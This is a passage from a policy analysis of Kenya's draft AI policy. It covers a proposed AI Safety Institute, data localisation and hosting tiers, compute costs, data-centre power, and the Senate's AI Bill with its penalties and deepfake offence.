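The focus on children could still give the institute a useful early project. It could test whether popular chatbots protect a 13-year-old who writes in Kiswahili as well as one who writes in English, then offer the method to other African countries. The tests would need only ordinary user accounts, and no government is likely to object to the aim.

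### The December proposal on cyberattacks and deepfakes

Whitehead reports that in early December a government technical committee proposed a national framework to counter AI-enabled cyber threats and deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video. The public evidence does not establish which committee this was.

There are two plausible candidates for the "government committee". One is the committee drafting the AI policy, which is also a technical committee and works with the State Department for ICT, the department under which iAfrica filed the story. But some of its members come from civil society and start-ups, so "government committee" would be a loose description. The other is the National Computer and Cybercrimes Coordination Committee, a state body that deals with cybersecurity. According to The Standard's *Government moves to bolster cybersecurity, tighten AI governance*,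 it jointly organised a conference at which Raymond Omollo, the principal secretary for internal security, warned about deepfakes, identity manipulation and online fraud. This committee is a better match for the story's subject, but the drafting committee better fits the link to the ICT department. It could also have been a third group.

The framework would join other government cybersecurity initiatives. Citizen Digital's *Gov't steps up cybersecurity, AI governance amid rising digital threats* reports that Parliament has approved a National Cybersecurity Agency. In November, the government launched the SecureKE Sovereign Security Operations Centre, a shared platform that helps public and private institutions detect, investigate and respond to attacks, according to allAfrica.

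If a fraudster cloned a county treasurer's voice and persuaded a clerk to transfer Sh8 million, the bank and the operations centre would have to act within hours to stop the money and find out how the attack worked. The AI Safety Institute would be too slow for that, but it could later test which voice-cloning tools copy a person without checking for consent, and whether detection software works on Kenyan accents. If the centre and the institute kept separate incident lists, the institute might never hear about the case. A single reporting form that both could read would be a simple way to prevent this.

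### A national institute, a shared one or foreign tests

The best argument for a Kenyan institute is that foreign testers are unlikely to look for Kenyan problems. Kambua summarises research by CIPESA, which found that developers train many of the AI systems used in Africa on data that does not reflect local conditions, and that the big platforms build their content moderation largely for the Global North. The harms can also be local. Capital FM describes a fake video in which the television journalist Yvonne Okwara seemed to interview the politician Jimi Wanjigi about a lucrative investment. A tester in London might not recognise either of them, and would have trouble judging how convincing the video would be to Kenyans. Similar fakes could spread before the general election in August 2027.

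Local data also matters for testing medical software. Suppose X-ray software misses 5 of 20 tuberculosis cases among Kenyan patients with HIV. With so few scans, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 47%. If it misses 25 of 100, the range narrows to about 18% to 34%, and a hospital could probably reject the software on that evidence. A foreign institute is unlikely to have 100 such scans, and Kenya's hospitals have good privacy reasons not to send theirs abroad.

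Kenya already has a strong voice abroad without an institute, which weakens another argument that supporters could make for creating one. Orwongo (2026) reports in *Kenya joins global elite shaping artificial intelligence rules* that Kenya led countries at the UN Environment Assembly in December 2025 to adopt the first global resolution linking AI governance with environmental sustainability. Saudi Arabia, Russia and the United Arab Emirates still forced the removal of references to AI's water and energy use, and a testing laboratory probably wouldn't have changed their minds. An institute would help more in technical meetings, where Kenya could bring its own test results.

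A shared African institute would let several countries split the cost and share the few available specialists. CIPESA favours regional cooperation on shared standards and knowledge, and shared languages make this practical, since Tanzania and Uganda could use a good Kiswahili test as easily as Kenya. A developer that ignores Kenya's government might also answer a request from ten governments. But those governments would first have to agree on a host, a budget and a director, which could take years. The institute would probably give Dholuo low priority, and it would have only as much legal power over a Kenyan hospital as its members gave it.

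Relying on foreign evaluations makes the most sense for severe risks from the most capable models. A model's ability to help someone write malware or make a biological weapon depends very little on the country where it is used. Repeating those tests would use up the institute's money and add little, unless prompts in Kenyan languages could bypass the safeguards. But foreign institutes choose what to test and how much to publish, and a government that wants strategic autonomy may not like depending on them.

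On balance, Kenya has a good case for a small institute with a narrower job than the draft suggests. It could focus on Kenyan languages, high-risk products that public bodies buy, and a national record of incidents, and rely on the network for the rest. If other African countries wanted to join, it could share its Kiswahili tests first and consider a common institute after they had worked together for a while. A dozen people at a Kenyan university could run the tests that need only public access, and the fake investment interviews would be an obvious place to start before the 2027 election.

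## Data, computing power and dependence on foreign providers

The ministry treats dependence on foreign providers as a problem in its own right. The AI Safety Institute could test a foreign chatbot, for example, but nobody in Kenya could keep it running if its owner withdrew it. "Sovereignty and strategic autonomy" is one of the draft's nine themes, and Issaias and Khaoma link it to a worry that Kenyan AI relies heavily on foreign platforms, cloud services, computing power and proprietary models.

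A hospital in Eldoret, for example, might buy transcription software from a British company that runs it in an American company's data centre in Ireland, using a third company's model. If any of the three doubled its price or left the market, the hospital could do very little. The ministry wants Kenya to keep the final say over the data and systems that matter most and to build more of its own, but it does not propose to cut links with foreign providers. Keeping the final say is also part of its reason for covering foreign firms.

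### Keeping sensitive data in Kenya

The ministry proposes data localisation for sensitive and strategic datasets, which would require them to be stored or processed in Kenya, with controls on sending them abroad. "Strategic" is a much vaguer term than "sensitive", which plainly covers medical records. For example, an official worried about foreign seed companies might want to keep a soil map in the country even though it contains nothing private.

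Kenya already has some data localisation rules. Under 2021 regulations made under the Data Protection Act, organisations that process personal data for elections, civil registration, public finance, health care and a few other purposes must either do so in Kenya or keep at least one working copy there. A hospital can therefore use a foreign cloud if it keeps a working copy in Kenya. If the new rules keep that option, they will change little for personal data, and their main addition will be the strategic datasets. If they remove it, many organisations will have to move their systems.

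### Hosting tiers: an identity system and a parks chatbot

The ministry also wants to sort computing work into tiers. Issaias and Khaoma report that "critical" systems would have to run in Kenya, while lower-risk work could use a commercial cloud or a mixture of the two.

The government already does something similar with its own data. Its Cloud Policy sorts data into three categories, and top-secret data must be stored on a government cloud in Kenya, according to TechArena. Bowmans, the firm where Issaias and Khaoma work, notes that private companies don't have to follow the policy, although the government expects cloud providers to. In March 2026 an official told Khusoko that guidelines on the roles of local and foreign providers were nearly ready.

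Two hypothetical systems show how the tiers might work. One matches fingerprints against the national identity database, and the other is a chatbot that tells tourists about park fees and opening hours.

| | Identity matching | Parks chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Fingerprints of most adults | Public information and tourists' questions |
| Effect of a two-day failure | People cannot get identity cards or prove who they are | Tourists phone the park |
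| Effect of a leak | Permanent, since nobody can change their fingerprints | Minor |
| Likely tier | Critical | Lower-risk |
| Hosting | Kenya, ideally at two sites | Any reputable cloud |

In May 2024, damage to two undersea cables slowed the internet across East Africa. An identity system hosted in Kenya could have kept working during the disruption, but a chatbot hosted in Europe might not have. A rule requiring the identity system to be hosted in Kenya would reduce the risk from cut cables, but if the whole system were in one building, a fire could shut it down, so a second site matters.

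It is harder to decide whether to host the X-ray software for Kakamega's hospitals in Kenya or abroad. The scans are sensitive, but a radiologist can still read them if the software fails. A mixed arrangement would probably suit it, with patient records kept in Kenya and scans sent abroad without patients' names.

The ministry should also keep these tiers separate from the risk tiers for AI systems. A lender's credit model is high-risk because it can treat applicants unfairly. That is a reason to audit the model but not to move it from Lisbon to Nairobi, since the move would not make it fairer.

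Hosting data and models in Kenya also gives the country less control than the word "sovereign" suggests. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a warrant can demand data from American companies even if the servers are abroad. A foreign developer can refuse to renew the licence for a model that runs in Nairobi. An open-weight model on Kenyan-owned machines would avoid both problems, though it might perform somewhat worse than the best closed models.

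### The compute access programme

"Compute" is the processing power that developers need to train and run AI models. Techpoint Africa reports that a National AI Compute Access Programme would make it affordable for researchers, start-ups, public institutions and other local innovators.

In May 2026, renting an Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI, cost about $13.55 an hour in Africa, compared with a global average of $7.32, according to allAfrica's *Africa's AI Future Hinges On Smaller, Local Data Centres* (2026). A university team that needed eight chips for 500 hours would pay $54,200 at the African price and $29,280 at the global average.

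Sarah Rees, whose company tracks these prices, blames limited supply and expensive energy. Supply is probably the bigger cause. Running a 1,200-watt chip for an hour would cost 30 cents even at a steep 25 cents per kilowatt-hour. Even if cooling doubled that, electricity would explain only about a tenth of the $6.23 gap. Cheap geothermal power would therefore help less than a larger supply of chips and more competition between the companies that rent them out.

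The ministry could buy computing equipment or give researchers vouchers to rent it. Buying would build local skills, and the draft stresses training people to maintain and repair such equipment. But chips age quickly, and a university that buys 100 of them needs enough work to keep them in steady use. Vouchers would be easier to start with, especially if researchers could spend them abroad on data that isn't sensitive.

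Even a small programme that rented 100 H100 chips around the clock for a year would pay about $11.9 million (Sh1.5 billion) at the average African price. CIPESA puts the ICT sector's whole allocation in the 2026/27 budget at Sh8.6 billion, mainly for broadband, digital skills and putting government services online. The same chips would cost about Sh700 million less at the global price. That difference is roughly what insisting on local computing could cost at present, although Kenyan prices may differ from the African average.

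Nobody seems to know how much computing power Kenya needs. Participants at a 2026 investment roundtable said a next step was to map the country's long-term requirements, iAfrica reported. It would be sensible to do this before buying computing capacity.

### Tax relief on AI chips

Kenya plans to ask the other members of the East African Community (EAC), a regional bloc with a common external tariff, to reclassify AI chips as educational equipment. Only Techpoint Africa reports this, so it deserves some caution.

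The benefit may be modest because the EAC's common tariff already lets most computers in without customs duty. The Kenyan government can change its 16% value added tax (VAT) by itself. VAT adds $48,000 to the price of a $300,000 server. A VAT-registered company can usually claim that back, but a university generally can't because education is exempt from the tax. If the aim is to help universities, a VAT exemption for them would be quicker than regional talks.

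The "educational" label is also a little odd, because a customs category applies to goods regardless of who buys them. A cryptocurrency miner could import the chips under it too. Restricting the relief to registered universities and start-ups would prevent this but add paperwork.

### Data collections for Kenyan languages

The proposed National African Languages and Voice AI Programme looks more achievable. It would build "governed data commons" for Kiswahili and indigenous languages. These are shared collections of recordings and texts, with rules on who may use them. Developers could then make AI tools that understand, for example, a farmer who speaks Kalenjin. Ogada also lists AI tools in Kiswahili and other Kenyan languages among the draft's aims.

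This work depends more on speakers, transcribers and trust than on expensive chips. A good collection of Dholuo speech could also outlast any particular model, since developers can reuse it for decades.

Deciding who gets access to language data is difficult. If the ministry treats the data as strategic and keeps it in Kenya, the big foreign chatbots may stay bad at Dholuo, which would hurt Dholuo speakers most. If anyone can download it free, a foreign company may use it to build products and sell them to the communities that supplied the recordings. A licence could let researchers and small firms use the data free, make large companies pay, and give part of the money to the communities. Somebody would still have to decide who represents the speakers of a language, a gap Muchiri found in the AI Strategy.

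### The draft National Data Governance Policy

The ministry's draft National Data Governance Policy of May 2026 mostly covers who may find, share and reuse data, while the AI policy covers where data and systems may be located. Gichana describes the data policy's main subject as non-personal data, such as rainfall records or bus timetables, which the Data Protection Act does not cover.

The data policy would create several new tools:

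- a National Data Asset Register, which lists the datasets that public bodies hold;
- a National API Gateway, through which government systems could exchange data securely in real time;
- single authoritative registries for subjects such as population, land and businesses;
- marketplaces and standard licences for lawful sharing and reuse.

A National Chief Data Officer would run the office in charge, and every ministry and county would appoint its own data officers. A start-up that wanted to predict crop disease could find the government's rainfall records in the register and use them under a standard licence, whereas at present it would probably have to know the right official to get them.

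The two policies depend on each other. Officials can't decide where a dataset must be hosted until they know it exists, so the register would be a natural place to record its hosting tier. That works only if both policies define "sensitive" and "strategic" the same way.

They could also require duplicate paperwork. The data policy proposes a Data Governance Impact Assessment for high-risk processing. Kakamega's X-ray software might then need that assessment, a data protection impact assessment and an AI impact assessment, all covering the same scans, when a single form with three parts would be enough.

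Benefit-sharing is the data policy's most ambitious and least developed idea. Communities whose data helps a company make money would receive something in return. The drafters have identified a real unfairness, since companies scrape websites without consent and pay annotators badly. But a model may learn from millions of sources, which makes it very hard to value one village's contribution. The language collections would be a good place to try the idea because their contributors are easier to identify.

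Gichana expected implementation to begin in July 2026, which was optimistic for a policy still in draft that June.

### The data protection commissioner's guidance notes

The Office of the Data Protection Commissioner produced the draft guidance notes on AI and on emerging technologies. They are separate from the ministry's AI policy and explain how organisations can use these technologies without breaking the Data Protection Act. They could affect companies sooner than the policy, because the commissioner already enforces the act.

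CIPESA commented on both notes after its August submission on the policy. Its warning about localisation concerns a requirement that organisations carry out an "adequacy assessment" before sending AI-processed personal data abroad, to judge whether the receiving country protects the data well enough.

Many AI tools send data abroad every time someone uses them. If a clinic in Nyeri asks a foreign model to summarise a patient's notes, the notes leave Kenya. The clinic has no lawyer who can assess Irish or American privacy law, so its safest choice would be to keep all its data in Kenya or give up the tool. If thousands of organisations did the same, Kenya would have blanket data localisation without anyone having decided on it.

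CIPESA found a similar risk in the note on emerging technologies, which restricts cloud systems tied to "the strategic interests of the state". CIPESA wants localisation only where a specific statute requires it.

CIPESA is predicting how cautious people will behave, and it does not say how many organisations have already pulled their data back. The warning is still persuasive because CIPESA has no cloud service to sell and asked the commissioner for stricter rules on most other subjects. The remedy would also take little effort. The commissioner could publish a list of countries with adequate protection and a standard contract for the rest, so that the clinic would only have to check the list.

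Most of CIPESA's other comments point out gaps. It asked the commissioner to:

- regulate the analysis of stored face and iris images as well as live surveillance;
- add voter targeting and synthetic political media to the list of high-risk uses before the 2027 election;
- protect the data that employers collect on annotators and moderators, such as performance records;
- cover the algorithms that choose what people see on social media;
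- require assessments before the state deploys systems such as automated tax invoicing or the calculation of health insurance premiums.

It also called for summaries of impact assessments on a public register, and for human reviewers with real authority to overturn automated decisions on matters such as jobs, credit and health care.

### Electricity and data centres

Hosting data and computing in Kenya requires buildings and reliable power. The *Biannual Energy & Petroleum Statistics Report Financial Year 2025/2026* (2026) from EPRA, Kenya's energy regulator, has the most detailed recent figures on the grid, and allAfrica has since reported newer ones.

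| Measure | Figure | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid capacity, including 200 MW of imports | 3,193 MW | December 2025 | EPRA |
| Record peak demand | 2,549 MW | 15 July 2026 | allAfrica |
| Renewable share of grid electricity | 78.79% | July to December 2025 | EPRA |
| Geothermal share of generation | 40.91% | Year to June 2026 | allAfrica |
| Operating data centres in Kenya | 19 | Mid-2026 | allAfrica |
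| Data-centre load in all of East Africa | 30 MW | 2025 | allAfrica |

Kenya's high share of renewable electricity will appeal to companies with climate targets, but the grid's spare capacity is limited. EPRA put effective capacity at 3,082 MW, about 530 MW above record peak demand. Two new geothermal plants at Menengai have since added 70 MW, after nearly a decade of delays (Kamau, *Menengai geothermal plants deliver 70MW to Kenya's grid*). The usable margin is smaller because dry weather cuts hydropower and the wind sometimes drops.

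Electricity demand peaks between seven and nine in the evening. Later at night, geothermal plants sometimes vent steam because nobody needs the electricity. A data centre that trained models overnight and slowed down during the evening peak could use some of that wasted energy, though a hospital system couldn't be so flexible.

Reliability is a bigger worry for critical systems. Macharia reports in *Kenya Power reliability slips as outage duration rises to three hours* that outages became longer and more frequent in the year to June 2026. Data centres have backup generators, but these cost money, and most burn diesel.

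### Stalled and proposed projects

The best-known project, a $1 billion data centre that the AI Strategy cited as proof of Kenya's appeal, has stalled. Microsoft and G42 announced in May 2024 that they would build it at Olkaria, in the Rift Valley, and run it on geothermal power. Semafor's *Energy shortfall ‘problem’ scuppers Kenya’s $1B Microsoft data center* (2026) reported in May 2026 that it was unlikely to go ahead. Africa Confidential's *Data centre boom hits power shortages* (2026) describes it only as suspended.

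President Ruto blamed a shortage of electricity and said that Kenya would have to "switch off half the country" to run the site. He was about right for the site at its full size. A one-gigawatt data centre running constantly would use 8,760 gigawatt-hours a year, about 56% of the roughly 15,700 that Kenya generated in the year to June 2026. But the companies planned to start with 100 MW, which would have used less than 6% of Kenya's generation. The grid could probably have carried that, although it was more than three times the combined load of all the data centres in East Africa.

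Money seems to have been the bigger problem. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reports that the government did not meet Microsoft's demand for guaranteed annual capacity payments, which presumably meant paying for a set amount of computing whether or not Kenya used it. Sandy Okoth of Invest Kenya likewise told a conference that the main obstacle was who would bear the risk, because G42 wanted state guarantees for the full expansion. If that account is right, the government was wise to refuse, because a guarantee of that size would have tied Kenya to one foreign supplier for years, when the aim was to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers.

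A data centre proposed for Mombasa would not use the grid. Whitehead (2026), in *Greek Firm Proposes $1.5bn Off-Grid AI Data Centre in Mombasa*, reports that Amaco Energy Group plans to spend Sh194 billion on it, more than the estimated cost of the whole AI Strategy. Wanzala, in *Greek firm eyes Sh194 billion smart-power system for AI-data centres*, reports that the project would run on liquefied natural gas and still needs approval. Kenya would have to import the gas, so the project would add a dependence on foreign fuel and give up the country's main advantage, clean electricity.

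Smaller projects look more promising. The Standard's *Tech firms launch country first sovereign cloud to protect sensitive data* covers Servernah, a cloud service that the Kenyan company Atlancis and its partners launched in Nairobi in June 2026. Servernah gives the government at least one local candidate for hosting critical systems. Participants at the investment roundtable also spoke of $250 million to $300 million that investors had earmarked for "AI factories", meaning data centres for AI, though Olkaria showed that earmarked money does not guarantee a finished building.

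### Microsoft's Nairobi engineers

Microsoft opened its Africa Development Centre, an engineering hub in Nairobi, in 2019. On 12 October 2026 it told staff there that it planned to close the hub, according to *Microsoft’s Africa Development Centre in Nairobi is inexplicably closing down* (Thome, 2026). *Microsoft’s Nairobi Engineering Hub Closes, Puts 400 Jobs at Risk* (Wakoba, 2026) estimates that about 400 engineering jobs are at risk, while allAfrica reports that only part of the centre will close. Microsoft says it will keep other employees in Kenya and continue to serve customers there.

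Nothing connects the closure to the draft policy. Microsoft, which had closed a similar centre in Lagos in 2024, described it as part of a global reorganisation. The closure illustrates the dependence that worries the ministry, because a decision made in the United States could remove hundreds of skilled jobs from Nairobi at once. A data localisation rule would not have saved those jobs. The government might recruit a few of the engineers for the AI Safety Institute or the secretariat, if it can pay enough.

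### The case for local control

Foreign suppliers can cut off customers for reasons outside the customers' control. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. India had not imposed those sanctions, yet the company lost access to its email until Microsoft restored it some days later. A refinery can survive several days without email, but a government that lost its identity or tax system for that long would be in serious trouble. Its contract with the supplier would offer little protection if a foreign government had ordered the suspension.

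Brookings says it is critical for security to keep sensitive health, financial and government data within national borders. The economic argument is that countries that only rent computing from abroad will find it hard to develop the skills to run it. Africa has 0.6% of the world's data-centre capacity, according to Africa Confidential. CIPESA has doubts about localisation, but reports that African delegates at a UN meeting in July 2026 wanted more control over how others use their data.

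Few supporters want complete self-sufficiency. One speaker at the Servernah launch called for "managed interdependence", in which Kenya keeps working with global companies but chooses what to control at home.

### The case against strict localisation

Local computing costs more, as the H100 prices show, and the smallest organisations would struggle most to pay the difference. It can also be less secure, because a large cloud company employs thousands of security specialists and can copy data across several countries, while a county government may have one technician. Inside Privacy had already warned cloud companies that the AI Strategy could lead to localisation rules or limits on government purchases. A foreign firm that has to build a separate system for a fairly small market may decide not to sell there.

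Trade commitments are another obstacle. Under the African Continental Free Trade Area's Protocol on Digital Trade, data should generally move freely between member states, with exceptions for legitimate public policy and essential security. Those exceptions would probably cover a rule that kept an identity database in Kenya, but probably not one that kept ordinary business data out of a Rwandan or South African data centre. CIPESA asks Kenya to follow the protocol for this reason.

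Broad localisation would also undermine the ministry's aim of making Kenya the regional leader in digital infrastructure, which depends on persuading Ugandan and Tanzanian customers to store their data in Nairobi. If Uganda and Tanzania copied a strict Kenyan rule, those customers would have to keep their data at home, and Kenya's 19 data centres would lose much of the market that could make them cheaper.

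The arguments for control are convincing for a few systems, such as identity, elections, tax and core health records, but weak for almost everything else. The ministry could publish a list of these systems, require each to have a working copy of its data in Kenya and a tested plan for changing suppliers, and let other organisations choose where they host. It could start with the tested plans, because a ministry does not know whether it can move its data off a foreign cloud until it has tried.

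## The Senate's AI Bill and the choice between policy and law

The ministry can decide where to host its own systems, but it will mostly need an act of Parliament to direct private companies. When it published its draft policy in July 2026, the Senate was already considering the AI Bill. Karen Nyamu, a senator nominated by her party, had sponsored the bill, which came from neither the ministry nor the Senate's ICT committee. It would create a different regulator from the one the ministry wants.

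### What is in the bill

The Senate published the bill on 19 February 2026 and gave it a first reading on 2 April, according to the Senate's digest of the bill, *The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (Parliament of Kenya, 2026). A first reading is a formal introduction without debate. The bill's sponsor, Karen Nyamu, wants to fill gaps in existing laws such as the Data Protection Act, according to *Karen Nyamu sponsors bill to regulate use of AI* (Nyarangi, 2026).

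The bill would create the office of Artificial Intelligence Commissioner, which could enter premises, demand records, investigate complaints and order companies to comply. The Public Service Commission would interview candidates and send three names to the President, who would nominate one for Parliament to approve. A Commissioner could serve two five-year terms.

The office is independent on paper, but the President could remove the Commissioner on grounds including incompetence if the Cabinet Secretary for ICT recommended it after an investigation by the Public Service Commission. That gives the minister a say in removing a Commissioner who might inspect the minister's own systems. Onyango (2026), in *Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026*, a policy brief from Strathmore University, calls the office "constitutionally anchored". This overstates its protection, because the Constitution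 doesn't mention an AI Commissioner and Parliament could abolish the office by amending the act.

A ten-member advisory committee would include people from the ministry, the data protection commissioner's office, the counties, business and civil society. The Commissioner would chair the committee, even though it is supposed to advise the Commissioner.

The bill sorts AI systems into four tiers:

- unacceptable risk, for systems that pose "severe threats", which the bill prohibits;
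- high risk, for systems in critical sectors such as health, education, farming, finance, security, employment and public administration;
- limited risk, for systems with moderate risks;
- minimal risk, for systems with negligible ones.

Anyone who supplies or deploys a high-risk system would have to assess its risks and its effect on human rights before using it, and keep records of its training data, inputs and outputs for at least five years. Suppliers would also have to report to the Commissioner every year. A company whose AI is likely to affect jobs would have to estimate how many people it could displace and help retrain them. The Commissioner would run regulatory sandboxes and give priority to products that meet national needs.

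The bill sets two levels of criminal penalties. Deploying a prohibited system, skipping a risk assessment, breaking the conditions of a sandbox or distributing a harmful deepfake could bring a fine of up to Sh5 million, up to two years in prison, or both. Failing to disclose required information, breaching ethical guidelines in a way that harms someone, or obstructing the Commissioner would carry a maximum of Sh1 million and six months in prison. Directors who knew of a company's offence and did not exercise due diligence would also be guilty.

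The Commissioner could also impose administrative fines, but the bill leaves their size to later regulations. Ngugi reported in October that fines could reach a percentage of annual turnover and that the bill would create an "AI Authority" alongside the Commissioner. Neither provision is in the text, which the law firm Oraro reproduces clause by clause in *The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026*.

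The text also needs a careful edit. Clause 35 lists the offences, but its penalties apply to offences "under section 34", which only requires public bodies to comply with the act. A defence lawyer could exploit this error. Clause 28 requires the "user" of an AI system to offer human review to people it affects, but clause 2 defines a user as anyone who interacts with a system or is affected by it. Read literally, this would make a woman whose bank used AI to refuse her a loan responsible for offering herself a human review.

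| | Draft policy | AI Bill |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Guides government; binds no company | Binding if enacted |
| Regulator | Council, working with existing regulators | AI Commissioner |
| Risk tiers | Tiers by impact, with only the high-risk one described | Four |
| Penalties | None | Up to Sh5 million and two years in prison |
| Status in early December 2026 | Comments closed; not adopted | No reported Senate vote; committee advises against it |

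### Too early, or badly drafted?

The law firm Bowmans asked in April whether the bill was "proposed too soon". Kenya had an AI strategy and was well into drafting a policy, so a law could get ahead of both. But most of Bowmans' reasons concern the bill's content, and delay alone would not fix those faults. The bill leaves the criteria for the tiers to later regulations, so a company cannot tell which duties it would have. The high-risk sectors are broad enough to cover routine software, and every AI system, however harmless, would need disclosures about its purpose, its limitations and the steps taken against bias.

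The uncertainty about tiers is a defect, because clause 2 defines a high-risk system by the harm it could do and clause 25 by the sector it is used in. In a June alert on small businesses, Oraro gave the example of a bank that uses AI to decide on loans and a small firm that uses it for bookkeeping. Both might count as finance, although only the bank can refuse someone credit. The simplest fix would be to list high-risk uses in the act and let the minister add to the list.

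The bill also has gaps in what it covers. Amnesty International Kenya and Watoto Watch Network object in their *AI Bill- Child Online Protection Memorandum* (2026) that it has no provision protecting children from AI. Onyango points out that it ignores differences in how well AI systems work across Kenya's more than 44 languages. He also wants it to cover foreign systems that affect people in Kenya. The ministry's draft goes much further in covering foreign systems, perhaps too far.

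### The cost to start-ups

Many Kenyan start-ups build products on models that other companies trained. Farming is on the list of critical sectors, and the bill requires five years of records for a high-risk system. A firm in Eldoret that adapts a foreign model to answer farmers' questions could not keep those records because it has never seen the training data. Vellum thinks the complexity of the high-risk duties could hold back new firms, and the bill does not reduce those duties for small companies.

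The fines are also badly scaled. The Bloggers Association of Kenya (BAKE) reports fears that a Sh5 million fine would ruin a YouTuber or a young company. Sh5 million is the maximum, and a court could impose much less, although BAKE's *Why Kenya's creative & non-profit sectors are sounding the alarm* calls it a flat fine. Still, the maximum is half the annual revenue of a start-up that brings in Sh10 million a year.

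Onyango objects that the same fine of Sh5 million, about $38,000, is far too small for multinationals because the largest AI firms take in more than that in an hour. A company with annual revenue of $400 billion takes in that much in about three seconds.

He proposes administrative fines of at least 2% of annual Kenyan revenue or global turnover, whichever is higher, and a separate capped scheme for small firms. On the start-up's Sh10 million, 2% would be Sh200,000. At that rate, the maximum fine would be lower than the bill's for any company with turnover below Sh250 million. Global turnover can never be less than Kenyan revenue, so the formula would always use the global figure. For a company with turnover of $400 billion, 2% would be $8 billion, which Kenya would have little hope of collecting. A percentage of Kenyan revenue would be easier to enforce.

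The Standard's *Inside Karen Nyamu's Artificial Intelligence Bill* suggests that start-ups with turnover below Sh100 million could skip full compliance audits and make simplified disclosures. This would help the Eldoret firm, but turnover is a poor guide to harm, because a tiny company can sell diagnostic software to 30 clinics. It would be better to exempt small firms from annual reports and complicated forms but still require the safety assessment for anything that could injure a patient.

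Oraro seems inconsistent about the penalties. Its clause-by-clause commentary calls them "reasonable and proportionate", while its June alert discusses them under the heading of disproportionate risk. The alert is more convincing because it considers a small business that uses someone else's image generator in good faith and gets a misleading picture. The bill gives that business no clear defence. Prison for breaking sandbox conditions seems especially unwise, since a start-up could avoid the risk by not joining a sandbox.

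### Deepfakes and political satire

The deepfake offence worries even people with no commercial interest in AI. The bill would make it a crime to create or distribute AI-generated content that uses someone's image, voice or likeness without explicit consent, if the content causes or is likely to cause "harm, misinformation, defamation or infringement of privacy".

In *What Kenya's AI Bill Gets Wrong About Political Expression*, published by Tech Policy Press, Orembo (2026) accepts that Kenya has a problem with deepfakes. Fake videos have targeted officials, and people have used explicit AI images to silence female politicians and activists. But she objects that the bill treats very different acts alike. A government that ran a prohibited mass surveillance system and a student who made a satirical picture of a politician could face the same maximum sentence. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, reserves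 its heaviest penalties for prohibited practices, uses administrative sanctions, and sets lighter labelling duties for satirical deepfakes.

The offence is in one respect broader than Orembo describes. She writes of deepfakes "intended to deceive, defame, or incite violence", but the text does not mention intent. A likelihood of misinformation is enough, and a politician is unlikely to give explicit consent to a caricature. The exclusion for personal use doesn't help the student, because it limits who counts as a deployer and the offence applies to any "person". The minister could make regulations exempting "legitimate uses of image manipulation", but that is weak protection for people who make fun of ministers.

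Orembo's best evidence is how the authorities already behave. Benson Ashiko was arrested in January 2025 over a viral post that depicted President Ruto's funeral, and charged with publishing false information. David Mokaya, a university student, was charged in 2024 over an AI-generated image of a presidential coffin and acquitted only in early 2026. Rose Njeri, a software developer, was arrested in May 2025 after building a tool that let citizens email objections to a finance bill. Parliament has since widened the cybercrime law behind some of these cases. Human Rights Watch's *Kenya New Cybercrime Amendments Threaten Online Expression* (2025) argues that the changes are overbroad and give the authorities more power to restrict speech.

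None of those prosecutions needed an AI law. This weakens the argument that Kenya must pass one to deal with political deepfakes, and it gives satirists good reason to fear another vague offence before the 2027 election. But the bill has one advantage over the ministry's draft, because it would cover a teenager who faked a sexual image of a classmate. Parliament could keep that protection with an offence limited to sexual images, fraud and deliberate deception about voting, plus an express defence for satire.

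### How European is the bill?

Critics often say that the bill copies the EU's AI Act. Jeremiah Onunga of Turkana University College tested a version of this claim in *Bridging global and local influences* (2026), published in the *African Journal of Information and Communication*. Onunga asks whether Kenya is transplanting the European model, by taking over its structure and definitions with little change, or localising it, by adapting the duties and institutions to Kenyan conditions.

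He used a content analysis to compare the EU's act with Kenya's AI Strategy and AI Bill on nine dimensions, including legal status, risk classification, human oversight and institutional capacity. He also drew on the Data Protection Act. He then devised a test of how well the Kenyan texts fit the country's needs. The test is based on the view that each country should adapt global standards to its culture, economic conditions and institutions rather than reject them.

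The Bill's four risk tiers match the EU's and are, in his terms, a transplant. He found more adaptation in the duties and institutions, which include human rights assessments, keeping records for five years and a dedicated Commissioner. He also argues that Kenya could not copy the EU's pre-sale checks because it doesn't have enough of the technical auditors, testing facilities and well-funded regulators they require.

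The finding on the tiers is solid because the two lists can be compared directly. The finding of local adaptation is weaker, because the EU's act also requires some deployers to assess effects on fundamental rights and requires companies to keep logs, though for a shorter minimum period. Onunga contrasts Kenya's concern about credit scoring with a European focus on public security and biometric surveillance, yet his summary of the EU's act lists creditworthiness among its high-risk uses. Because the study compares texts, it can show resemblance but not which sources the drafters used. Its test also assumes that adaptation is desirable, so it cannot show whether copying without adaptation would have worked.

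The bill seems to take at least part of the AI Commissioner's office from Kenya's own Data Protection Act. Its clause on the Commissioner's budget allows reserves for whatever "the Data Commissioner may deem fit", apparently because the drafters forgot to change "Data" to "AI".

The bill borrows the EU's risk categories without the detail that makes them usable, such as the EU's list of high-risk uses and its lower fines for small firms. This is a more useful objection than the categories' foreign origin, which matters less than whether they work. Sharing the EU's tiers would help a Kenyan company that sells in Europe.

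### What the Senate committee decided

The Senate sent the bill to its Standing Committee on Information, Communication and Technology. Senate rules gave the committee 30 days to report, so its report was due on 2 May. But Ngugi reported in April that the public had until 5 May to comment, so the committee could hardly have read all the comments and still met its deadline.

The first news of a decision came more than five months late, on 16 October, when Ngugi reported that the committee had rejected the bill because its penalties were too harsh and its rules too heavy for a young industry. On 4 December Whitehead reported that a Senate committee had recommended that the Senate not proceed with the bill because AI legislation should wait for the national policy.

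These are probably two accounts of one decision. Most likely, the committee had decided by mid-October, and its formal recommendation reached the Senate, or at least the press, some weeks later. The committee may instead have returned to the bill in November and added the argument about the policy. Its written report would show which happened, but it does not appear to be publicly available.

If the bill's penalties are too harsh and its duties too heavy, senators could amend it and pass it. But if a law has to wait for the policy, even a perfect bill would be too early. A committee could reasonably hold both views, but Nyamu would need to know which mattered more before deciding whether to rewrite her bill.

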